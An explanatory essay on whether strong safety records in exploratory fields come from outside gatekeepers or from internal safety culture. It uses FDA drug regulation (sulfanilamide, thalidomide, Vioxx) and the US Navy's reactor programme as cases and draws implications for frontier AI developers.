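# Whether strong safety records in exploratory fields come from regulators or from internal culture

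## The dispute and why a good record does not settle it

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger, bad news and dissent. Psychologists and engineers use the idea to explain why some organisations run very dangerous equipment for decades with few serious accidents. The usual example is airlines, which mostly repeat familiar operations. Exploratory fields are a harder case because they are still finding out what their technology can do, so nobody can list all the hazards in advance. Drug development is one such field, and nuclear weapons and the first submarine reactors were others. All three have a reputation for safety, but people disagree about whether the credit belongs to the habits of those who did the work or to outside bodies that could stop them.

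The dispute matters in practice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most of their work needs no regulator's permission. These companies could in principle build a strong safety culture themselves, if culture is what produced the good records in other fields. But if regulators produced those records, the companies' own promises are a weak substitute, because the companies can withdraw them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

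### How the argument runs

The dispute usually starts with pessimism about research labs. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (Raemon, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at plans in which a lab makes its AI more capable step by step and stops when the next step looks too dangerous. Such a plan only works if the staff see an indefinite pause as a real possibility, and Raemon doubts that they would. Careful work is slow and annoying, employees who don't believe in the danger will work around the procedures, and researchers who dislike a pause can quit and carry on at another company. Culture also changes slowly. According to a graph that Raemon only half trusts, a hospital group in Iowa needed about eight years of management effort to reduce its rate of serious errors.

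A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* argued that an organisation can have only one top priority. Any priority other than operating safely will override safety too often, but a company that puts operating safely first will probably never get started. On this view, a lab that races for capability cannot reach the highest level of safety culture.

The optimists answer with examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states their position, that organisations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) offers nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants as models for AI. Both works draw on research into "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems at full capacity with very few accidents. But a carrier crew operates a finished machine,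 and as Raemon pointed out in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), crews and plant operators attempt roughly the same thing again and again and find out quickly when they have got it wrong. Researchers often don't get such quick feedback. Better counterexamples are therefore organisations that had to do something new: drug companies that give new molecules to people, the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the US Navy engineers who first put a reactor in a submarine. These organisations were also under pressure to deliver, so if their records are as good as their reputations, they show that an organisation can race and still be safe.

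The other side replies that all of them were supervised. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell, and outside officials and reviewers examined the weapons and reactor programmes. So the examples may show only that exploratory work can be safe under supervision, which is not much help to a company that has no supervisor.

### The scale of safety cultures

Both sides talk about the "top" of a scale that comes from a typology the sociologist Ron Westrum devised in 1988. He sorted organisations by how they handle information, above all unwelcome information, and traced the differences to what their leaders care about.

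In a pathological organisation, leaders care about personal power. People hoard information or use it as a weapon, and they blame whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic organisation, leaders care about rules and departmental turf. They tolerate the messenger, but the news goes through the standard channels even when these are too slow. In a generative organisation, leaders care about the mission, and people take information to whoever needs it, across departments if necessary. Westrum's example is a Massachusetts hospital that found 20 wrong diagnoses among 279 prostate biopsies. The hospital hired consultants to check about 6,000 more, reported itself to the state and wrote to its patients.

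The psychologist Hudson (2003), in *Applying the lessons of high risk industries to health care*, stretched the three types into a ladder of five stages. He renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative", partly because people find it easier to admit to that word. One sign of each stage:

- Pathological: managers think accidents are the workers' fault, and their own worry is getting caught by the regulator.
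- Reactive: the company does a great deal after each accident and little in between.
- Calculative: there are audits and plenty of data, but the workforce waits for management to impose the next measure.
- Proactive: workers themselves start to bring problems forward.
- Generative: a long run without accidents makes people uneasy, because they suspect they have stopped looking.

The top levels of Westrum's typology and Hudson's ladder differ in a way that matters for AI. Westrum held that good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are. A lab could be generative in his sense, with information of every kind quickly reaching the people who need it, and use it all to advance capability. Hudson's top stage also requires safety to be an inherent part of the business. The claim that a racing lab cannot reach the top is therefore much more plausible for Hudson's ladder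 than for Westrum's typology.

Neither scheme explains what moves an organisation upward. Hudson credited commercial aviation's record mainly to good attitudes, and the oil and gas industry's to management systems, which companies adopted partly under threat of legal sanction after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Even his aviation case is mixed, because regulators license pilots and certify aircraft. Hudson wrote of "a culture of safety, whether internal or imposed". The difference hardly mattered for his advice to hospitals, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether AI companies need a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already draws on the ladder, recommending that auditors of AI companies judge whether a company's culture leads people to look for hidden faults before they cause incidents, as well as whether safety policies exist.

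### Four kinds of outside control

The term "outside body" covers organizations with very different powers. Work cannot proceed until a gatekeeper grants the permission the law requires, such as the certificate an airliner needs before it carries passengers. An inspector can enter, look and punish, but the work needs no prior approval, so it continues if the inspector does nothing.

An outside adviser can examine and recommend but cannot forbid. Accident investigators typically work this way. Australia's investigation bureau was willing to publish embarrassing findings about organisations, and Hudson thought the attitudes behind the bureau had something to do with the region's good flying record. An industry peer body belongs to the firms it assesses. American nuclear utilities set one up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and it sends teams to assess its members' plants. Its influence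 comes from members' embarrassment in front of competitors and from what those competitors may do in response.

One agency can fill several of these roles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, both licenses and inspects power plants. The roles still need separate names, because evidence that outsiders were present does not show that they could have stopped anything. If an organisation always follows an adviser's recommendations, the adviser may be as effective as a gatekeeper, but only while the organisation keeps listening, and its culture deserves some of the credit for that.

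### One record, several explanations

Suppose an industry develops 100 products that would seriously harm people. (The numbers are invented.) In one case, the companies' internal checks stop 80 of them and a regulator stops 18 of the remaining 20. In another, there is no regulator, and internal checks stop 98. Two products reach the public in both cases, so the record of harm is the same.

In symbols, if N is the number of dangerous products, c the share that internal checks stop, and g the share of the remainder that the gatekeeper stops, then

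harms = N × (1 − c) × (1 − g).

The record supplies only one number, which is not enough to determine both c and g. Any pair that makes the product of the brackets 0.02 fits the record equally well, including c = 0.9 with g = 0.8.

The pairs produce different results if somebody removes the gate. If internal checks in the first world carry on as before, harms rise from 2 to 20. But perhaps those checks were good only because the gate existed, since no company wants to spend years on a product that a regulator will refuse. If they stop only 40 without the gate, harms rise to 60.

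| World | Internal checks stop | Gatekeeper stops | Harms on record | Harms without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, with checks that stand on their own | 80 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Gate, with checks that depend on it | 80 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| No gate | 98 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

So the same record of two harms could occur with a gatekeeper that prevents 18 harms, with one that prevents 58, or with no gatekeeper. In the second case, the gatekeeper stops 18 harms itself, and the companies stop the other 40 because the gatekeeper is there.

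A list of the gatekeeper's refusals would distinguish the third world from the first two, but not the first from the second, because the same 18 refusals appear in both. A short list could mean that the gatekeeper is lax, or that companies fear it so much that they submit only good products. The gatekeeper may also deter companies from starting some dangerous products. If removing it doubled the number of dangerous ideas that companies pursued, to 200, and internal checks stopped 40% of them, the remaining 120 would cause harm.

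Dependence can also run the other way. People may relax because they expect somebody else to catch the mistake, or may come to see the rules as the regulator's business. If internal checks rose to 95 after the gate was removed, its removal would bring 5 harms rather than 20. Some anecdotes from biological laboratories suggest this happens. A former lab worker told Raemon that staff put in the least safety effort they could get away with, while lab leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could plausibly claim. Another commenter under the post described a high-containment virus lab where entry required about a month of training and an exam, yet people still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. Both accounts are second-hand and hardly prove that strict outside rules produce bad habits, but they are a reason not to assume that such rules produce good ones.

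The formula also treats culture as something a company could carry unchanged from one legal setting to another, an assumption that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against. The paper draws on the scholar Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. According to the paper, culture shapes which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. A law can plausibly change that, for instance by protecting the employee who refuses to go ahead. In that case c is partly a result of g, and a good record can't be cleanly divided between them.

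Settling the dispute would require comparing the same industry with and without a regulator, and history seldom allows that. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and noted that there is only one nuclear history, with no alternative version to compare it with. Among the works on domestic safety regulation, Hatz found calls for both a strong internal culture and an external oversight body. Recommending both may well be good advice, but it doesn't require knowing which one produced the safety record, and a company that has only one of them needs to know that.

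### What zero accidents can show

For the worst harms the count is often zero, which is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Let p be the chance of disaster in a single trial, such as a flight or a year of running a reactor. The chance that n trials all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero events in n trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

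A thousand reactor-years without an accident is therefore compatible with a rate of one accident every 333 reactor-years. Ruling out a rate worse than one in a million takes three million trials without an accident. If an AI company has released ten models without a catastrophe, that record alone cannot exclude a risk of about 26% per release. (The shortcut gives 30%, because it overstates the risk slightly when n is small.) There may be good reasons to think the risk is much lower, but they have to come from something other than the record.

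That is the favourable case, because the rule assumes that all the trials are alike. In an exploratory field they differ, since each new molecule or more capable model is unlike the last. A clean record with weaker models therefore does not set an upper limit on the risk of a stronger one.

Luck also misleads anyone who studies only the successes. If 100 organisations each carry out 1,000 operations, and each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, about 37 of the organisations will have a spotless record by chance. A researcher who visited those 37 would surely find some shared habits and might credit those habits for their safety. Research on high reliability organisations may have this problem, since researchers chose the organisations for their reliability. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) discusses that research alongside Charles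 Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system. A clean record cannot refute Perrow if the usual time between such accidents is longer than the period the record covers.

Near misses are more common than disasters, but counting them does not settle the dispute, because the number people report depends on the culture under study. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital departments, those whose nursing supervisors encouraged openness reported far more errors, with a tenfold gap between the extremes. Westrum thought the open departments were probably hiding fewer errors, not making more. A regulator who ranked the departments by reported errors could easily have put the best ones last.

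### The four positions

The records are open to four competing explanations. On the culture view, safety comes from the habits and priorities of the people inside, which a determined organisation can build without outside supervision. On the gatekeeper view, safety comes from outside bodies with the legal power to refuse permission, and is likely to give way to speed where they are missing. A third view is that culture and regulation produce each other, because outside pressure gives organisations a reason to develop good habits, and people with good habits make the outside body's work possible. Doubters think the records are weaker than their reputation, because luck, secrecy or a short run of years has made dangerous work look safe.

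## The case for gatekeepers: drugs and the FDA

Prescription drugs are the best example for the gatekeeper view because the United States has had periods both with and without a gatekeeper for new medicines. Before 1938, a company could sell a new medicine without seeking permission. Since then, new medicines have had to pass review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. Congress made that review stricter in 1962.

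Comparing drugs before and after 1938 doesn't prove much by itself, because medicine improved in many other ways over the same decades. The history of drug regulation has a few more useful cases, in which the same company, with the same habits, faced a strong regulator in one place and a weak one, or none, in another.

### Selling without permission

In 1937 the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide was new and popular, and patients took it safely as tablets or powder. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the company sent out 633 shipments across the country. Diethylene glycol is an antifreeze that destroys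 the kidneys, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

The hazard was foreseeable. According to Ballentine, a few simple animal tests would have revealed it, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic. Massengill also had a commercial incentive to avoid selling a lethal drug. But no law required a safety test, and the company didn't do one. Its owner said afterwards that he felt no responsibility, because there had been no error in manufacture.

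The FDA could act only because of the product's name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't, so the agency seized it for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. Almost the entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the product, and officials recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

One careless firm doesn't show that the others were careless. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner at the time, thought the problem was widespread, and pointed to dinitrophenol, another new drug that had killed and blinded people. Campbell had a reason to pick the worst cases, since he was campaigning for a stronger law, but those cases involved more than one drug.

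A drug bill had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the act. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA's job from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

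The FDA's review was weak by later standards. Officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data, but if they did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency in 1960, understood that a drug had once got through because someone missed the deadline.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in West Germany in 1957. It was available without prescription, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The review *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* reports that companies distributed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. That September, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati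 applied to sell it in the United States.

The application went to Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had been at the FDA for about a month. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy one for a beginner. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that she and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal studies all found gaps. Most of Merrell's reports from doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Animals tolerated huge doses, but they absorbed the drug very poorly, so their good health was weak evidence that it was safe.

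The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and kept finding deficiencies as the company sent more. In early 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor who had seen painful nerve damage in patients on long courses of thalidomide. Merrell's contact man had also seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult's nerves in a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine, and asked what the company knew about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another and offered a warning label instead.

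Kelsey objected to thalidomide without knowing that it deformed babies. That news came from Germany in November 1961, and it surprised her. She later said that her objections had been theoretical and rested largely on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. For an exploratory field, this is the most important detail in the story, because it shows that a gatekeeper doesn't have to know what will go wrong. If the company carries the burden of proof, a regulator can hold a product back for lack of evidence, which gives unforeseen hazards time to appear elsewhere. Thalidomide's harm appeared mostly in West Germany. This is uncomfortable for the argument, because if every country had waited, the tests of the day might well have missed the danger.

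The number of affected children varied widely between countries. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a study of a later drug scandal, gives about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. West Germany had no effective drug law. Kelsey remembered about 17 in the United States, and Time's *Medicine* pages reported at least 56 in Canada in 1962. The last column below divides each country's count by its approximate population at the time, which was 56 million in West Germany, 183 million in the United States and 18 million in Canada.

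| Country | Could companies sell thalidomide? | Known affected children | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Yes, from 1957 to 1961 | about 5,000 | about 90 |
| Canada | Yes, for about a year | at least 56 | about 3 |
| United States | No | about 17 | about 0.1 |

Canada is a less famous comparison than Germany but a better one for judging where safety comes from, because Merrell was selling thalidomide there while the FDA held up its American application. The company presumably had much the same attitude to risk in both countries, yet the rate of known injuries was about 30 times higher in Canada. The counts are incomplete, since Kelsey did not think the FDA had found every American case, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended early. Canada also had a drug regulator, which had licensed thalidomide, so the comparison is between a regulator that approved the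 drug and one that repeatedly withheld approval.

While Merrell waited for the FDA's answer, it gave millions of thalidomide pills to more than 1,200 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, a podcast transcript. Companies then needed no permission to give doctors an unapproved drug for "investigation". Kelsey had seen a list of 30 or 40 doctors. She later learned that Merrell had told many of the others that approval was close and that they needn't bother much about keeping records. When Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany, Merrell first warned just 37 American doctors, and the rest heard nothing for months.

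About half of the 17 American cases involved pills from abroad. The others came from Merrell's "trials", the one step that did not require FDA approval.

It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the law and how much to Kelsey. John Swann, a historian at the FDA, told The World (2013) that the law had worked. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who spent six weeks investigating the cases in Germany, argued in 1962 that thalidomide could have passed under the American law of the time. Both may be right, since the law allowed a reviewer to keep refusing but did not require it. The FDA had only a dozen or so doctors reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time, and Kelsey had heard stories of earlier reviewers lunching at fancy restaurants with company representatives. A less stubborn reviewer might have given in. The strongest example for the gatekeeper view therefore involves some safety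 culture, but within the regulator.

### How approval works

Thalidomide revived a stalled drug bill, as sulfanilamide had revived an earlier one, and Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. They had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, using adequate and well-controlled studies, which Robert Temple of the FDA called "a revolutionary requirement". Patients had to consent to taking experimental drugs, because the FDA's visits to Merrell's 1,200 doctors had shown that many patients did not know they were taking one. Regulations in 1963 extended the FDA's gatekeeping to trials, closing the gap that Merrell had used.

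Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. The regulator requires the firm to test its product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. For a drug, the steps are these:

1. **Laboratory and animal tests.** The company finds a promising molecule and studies it before the FDA is involved.
2. **Permission to begin human trials.** The company sends the FDA the chemistry, the animal results and a plan that covers who will run the trials and what sort of people will take the drug. Without the agency's agreement, as the Congressional Research Service (2012) explains, the company cannot go on to test it in people.
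3. **Trials.** Phase I looks for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who do. The company must report alarming side effects at once, and the FDA can stop the trial.
4. **Application.** The company submits everything it has learned. Merrell's application for thalidomide filled four volumes, each the size of a big-city phone book. By the time of Kelsey's oral history, 150 to 200 volumes was normal.
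5. **Decision.** The FDA allows the company to sell the drug, or doesn't.
6. **Monitoring.** Doctors and companies report harms, and the FDA can demand new warnings, order further studies or take the drug off the market.

The FDA's veto blocks bad products at step 5. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the regulator's power over testing also depends on this veto. The FDA can insist on a properly designed trial because the company can't sell the drug without the result.

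We can check that claim at step 6, when the company already has approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The companies had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%, and had submitted results from another 8 for FDA review. Some of the missing studies probably needed more than five years, and others may have proved impractical. Still, these companies had finished the trials they needed for approval. If a company's internal culture were the main driver of its safety research, approval shouldn't make so much difference to whether the research gets done.

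A company facing a veto has a reason to produce good results, but not necessarily honest ones. Kelsey later ran a small FDA group that visited the doctors who conducted trials and compared their records with what the companies had submitted. Earlier visits had found serious discrepancies, including falsified data. So the FDA's veto also relies on inspectors, and on someone at the agency thinking to send them.

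### Why a veto makes firms test more

Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), turned the argument about incentives into a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm has a product whose true quality, x, lies between 0 and 1. Neither player knows x, but the firm starts with a better guess. At each point the firm can test the product, submit it for approval or give up. It can run up to two tests, each ending in a public success or failure, and both testing and submitting cost money. If the regulator approves the product, the firm earns x and the regulator gets x − k, where k is the quality the regulator insists on. If not, the product is worth nothing to either.

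Suppose a promising product has an expected quality of 3/10 before any tests, and a poor one 2/10. The firm knows which kind it has, but the regulator doesn't. In the model, a successful test adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and a failed test adds one only to the bottom. Let k be 0.32.

| Expected quality | No tests | One success | One success, one failure | Two successes |
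|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising product | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Poor product | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

No untested product meets the standard, so the firm has to test or give up. A promising product needs one success to get over 0.32, and a poor one needs two. After two failures the firm always gives up. After one, a firm with a poor product may give up if another test is expensive. In these cases the firm stops before the regulator has refused anything, because it can work out what the answer would be.

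Without the regulator, the firm in this model would never test. It earns x whatever x turns out to be, and x is never negative, so a test could only cost it money. This is too pessimistic, because the model leaves out lawsuits, reputation and conscience. A real company that expected to suffer if its drug killed people would do some testing on its own. But if the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's, the firm still has a reason to keep testing after it would have been willing to sell.

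This assumption is also the main point of disagreement with the culture view. Carpenter and Ting note that a regulator whose standard is lower than the firm's has no need to put up hurdles. If a company had an excellent safety culture, requiring approval would therefore add little except paperwork. The gatekeeper view assumes that few companies have such a culture, or that few keep it when a competitor is about to get to market first.

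The regulator in the model also makes mistakes. It can't tell a promising product with one success from a poor product with one success, so it sometimes approves the poor one and sometimes rejects the promising one. The threat of rejection keeps companies from submitting the worst products, but the regulator can't reliably screen out those that fall just short. Carpenter and Ting tested some of the model's less obvious predictions on FDA approvals of new drugs. They found consistent support for the prediction that, in certain conditions, larger firms get fewer bad drugs approved. The data are observational and can't show how many deaths the FDA prevents, but they fit the idea that companies consider the regulator's likely response when choosing what to submit.

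A company with many products has a further incentive to behave well. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company depends on its next approvals and wants to stay on good terms with the FDA. This incentive should apply even to products the FDA isn't examining. It had little effect on Merrell's behaviour in 1961, although the FDA had less power over companies then.

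### Who stops the bad drugs?

Defenders of the culture view can point out that companies stop far more drugs than the FDA does. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 molecules that companies had tested in people over roughly 30 years. The companies submitted only 2,789 of them (16.7%) to the FDA and abandoned or stalled the rest. Even if the FDA had refused every application, companies would have stopped about five drugs for each one the agency turned down.

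Many of those drugs had nothing wrong with their safety, so the fact that companies dropped them doesn't by itself show strong internal checks. Companies also drop drugs because they don't work, because a rival has a better one, or because the money has run out. Even dropping a drug that doesn't work is partly an effect of regulation. The 1938 law covered only safety, and companies could sell a harmless but useless new drug until the 1962 law stopped them. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm itself decides to abandon each product it drops, but it would have sold all of them if there had been no regulator.

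Massengill and Merrell are discouraging examples of what companies do without a gatekeeper, but they are famous because people were hurt. Plenty of companies before 1938 presumably did test their products, and nobody recorded the poisonings they avoided. The two cases show that the ordinary motives for care can fail badly, but not how often they do.

Companies ordinarily fear lawsuits and a ruined reputation, and economists sometimes argue that these fears could do most of what a regulator does. They work best when people can trace an injury to its cause. Thalidomide sold heavily for about four years before people made the connection, even though the injuries were conspicuous and rare. Kelsey recalled that specialists in birth defects had trouble accepting the link because the drug hurt the baby at doses that did nothing to the mother, and that the company dismissed it as a false association.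 A company has less to fear from a court if it expects to be out of reach, or at least hard to blame, when the harm is discovered. Controlled trials before approval also help because they can produce the evidence that a court or newspaper would need.

### When the gate lets something through

Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, is the most prominent failure of the modern system. The FDA approved it after it had passed through all the steps above. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. According to Carpenter and Ting, David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, suggested in a controversial memorandum that the drug had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Other researchers might arrive at a different number, but on any estimate near this one, Vioxx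 killed more people than sulfanilamide did.

Vioxx shows that an approved drug can still be unsafe. It is weaker evidence for the culture view, because neither Merck's own checks nor any fear of being sued had stopped the drug before it reached the FDA. The case also shows that some harms are harder to detect than others. Doctors eventually noticed babies born without limbs because such births were so unusual, but no doctor is surprised when a 65-year-old has a heart attack. Only a trial with a comparison group is likely to reveal that a painkiller has doubled the risk. A trial did reveal this about Vioxx, but about five years too late for many patients.

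If the FDA's scrutiny protects people, then hurried scrutiny should protect them less. Congress created a way to test this in 1992, when it let the agency charge companies fees and the agency in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems once they were on sale. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the researchers considered whether these drugs were riskier to begin with. They blamed the deadlines after finding that the drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their class, to have gone before an advisory committee or to treat conditions that put many people in hospital.

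The study is valuable because it helps separate the effect of the FDA's care from the effect of company culture. There is no obvious reason a company's internal culture would be worse for drugs whose reviews happen to finish in the last weeks before a deadline. However, the FDA disputed the analysis, and the researchers' checks can't fully exclude another explanation. Reviewers may take until the last minute over applications that are doubtful for reasons no database records. Those drugs would then have been worse from the start, and the deadline would only have determined when the FDA finished reviewing them. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that rushing a review makes it less effective.

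Comparing drugs with dietary supplements gives only weak evidence about whether FDA approval prevents harm, because the two differ in many other ways. Under a 1994 law, American companies can sell most supplements without FDA approval, although people take them for their health much as they take medicines. A higher rate of injury from supplements would count in favour of requiring approval if the products were otherwise alike. But many supplements are vitamins or herbs that people have taken for generations, whereas new drugs are potent by design. The companies and customers also differ. People tend to choose supplements for themselves and may never mention them to a doctor, so a supplement could do a lot of harm before anyone counted it. Injury reports are therefore hard to interpret, since many injuries may be missed and a high total might only reflect how many people take the products.

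### The price of refusing

The oldest complaint against the FDA is that it is too cautious. In a critique of the agency, the libertarian Cato Institute argues that officials have good reason to fear approving a bad product more than keeping out a good one. The thalidomide disaster is widely known, but people who die while a useful drug is under review usually don't know the drug exists, so newspapers and Congress don't protest on their behalf.

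The standard example of this "drug lag" is the beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients later than patients elsewhere. William Wardell, a physician and critic of the agency, estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. If he was right, the delay killed as many people each year as the number of children thalidomide is known to have injured worldwide. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but they note that Wardell had no rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no later study that confirmed or refuted it. The journalist Philip Hilts put the deaths lower and blamed the FDA less, but they found his account thinly supported too.

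In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether the FDA's standard is too strict, a question about the best value of k that Carpenter and Ting deliberately leave aside. The answer matters a great deal to anyone designing a regulator, since one that saves hundreds of people from bad drugs but denies thousands the use of good ones isn't worth having. But it doesn't settle who made the drugs on sale safe. On that question, critics of the standard concede more than they may intend, because their complaint assumes that the FDA's demands change what companies do, often adding years and great expense. If companies would have run the same trials anyway, to the same standard and with the same patience, the FDA would cause very little delay. The critics could still be right that much of the extra effort catches no bad drugs.

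## The case for internal culture: the US Navy's reactors

Unlike new drugs, the US Navy's reactors don't need an independent regulator's approval. The Navy has run them at sea since 1955, mostly in submarines, where the crew sleeps near the reactor. NASA (2003), which studied the programme to help make its own spacecraft safer, counted 27 reactor designs in 210 ships and more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The programme reported no reactor accident in that time.

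The US Navy's reactor programme is the hardest case for the gatekeeper view, because the organisation that wanted the reactors also decided whether they were safe enough. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, ran the office in charge, Naval Reactors, for 34 years from its start in 1948. He was in a race with the Soviet Union, and nobody had ever put a reactor in a submarine. The early programme therefore combined exploratory work with pressure to hurry, two conditions that pessimists think are incompatible with the best safety culture.

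### An office that sets its own rules

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one director heads both halves. Its powers come from an executive order that President Reagan signed in 1982. Under the order, the director supervises the design, purchase, testing, repair and disposal of the Navy's reactors, and is also responsible for their safety, which includes "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" to protect workers, the public and the environment (Reagan Library, 1982).

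Most of the bodies that oversee other American nuclear sites have no authority over the Navy's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian power plants but not naval reactors. In 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Energy Department's military sites, but by law the Board has no authority over any facility or activity that Reagan's order covers. Since 2002 federal law has also exempted the naval programme from the department's worker-safety regulations. The GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that Naval Reactors had historically been exempt from most oversight (GAO 1991).

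The exemption from NRC licensing matters more here than the exclusion from the Safety Board, because the NRC can refuse a license. The Board makes recommendations, so bringing the Navy's laboratories under it would have given them another outside adviser.

Environmental inspectors are the main exception. They can enter the programme's laboratories and land sites, and between January 1988 and June 1990 New York State inspected two of those sites 24 times without finding anything reportable. But they checked landfills, air and water, and had no authority over how the reactors were run.

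### How the office makes decisions

NASA's account is the most detailed public description of how Naval Reactors works. It came out in July 2003, five months after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, when NASA was keen to learn what other organisations did better. It relies largely on meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and one of the office's senior officials co-signed it for accuracy. It is therefore well informed, but it partly reflects the office's own view of how it works.

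The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest set by law for any American military post. A director who stays that long is more likely to have to deal with an awkward problem than a manager who expects to move on in two years and can leave it to a successor.

Decisions go through a slow written procedure. Suppose an engineer at one of the programme's two laboratories wants to change a valve. The laboratory writes a recommendation without first asking headquarters which answer it prefers, and must record any dissent and explain why it didn't follow it. An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and sends it to specialists in every field the change affects. A pink copy goes to the director, who can put the letter on hold. Each specialist must be satisfied that the change is sound in their own field and makes sense as a whole. If the engineers and their section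 heads can't agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director either decides or asks for more analysis.

Managers are supposed to look for objections even when nobody has offered one. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, had said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. He also had many ways of hearing bad news. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors spoke to him privately at least every two weeks, and the field offices sent him letters just as often. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter, or every month while their ships were in maintenance. To hide a problem, a manager would have had to keep it out of several people's letters.

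Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section, although it is sometimes described as having no safety office. The section analyses possible accidents and comments on proposals, but it has no special veto. If it disagrees with the engineers, the dispute goes up to the director like any other. This is meant to prevent an engineer who designs a pump from treating the pump's safety as somebody else's job. But the arrangement relies heavily on the director's judgement.

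The office also removes some of the usual reasons to hurry. Its three main contractors recover their costs and receive a fixed fee, with no bonuses or incentive awards, so they don't earn more by finishing early. They also have little financial reason to keep costs down, and a navy can tolerate that more easily than a company can.

Staff spend a lot of time on trivial faults because they believe these lead to serious ones. Future ship captains hear one lecture about megacuries of radioactivity and another about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. More than 5,000 people in the programme have also taken a three-hour seminar on the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, although it did not involve reactors. This behaviour fits quite well with Hudson's generative stage, in which a long run without accidents makes people uneasy.

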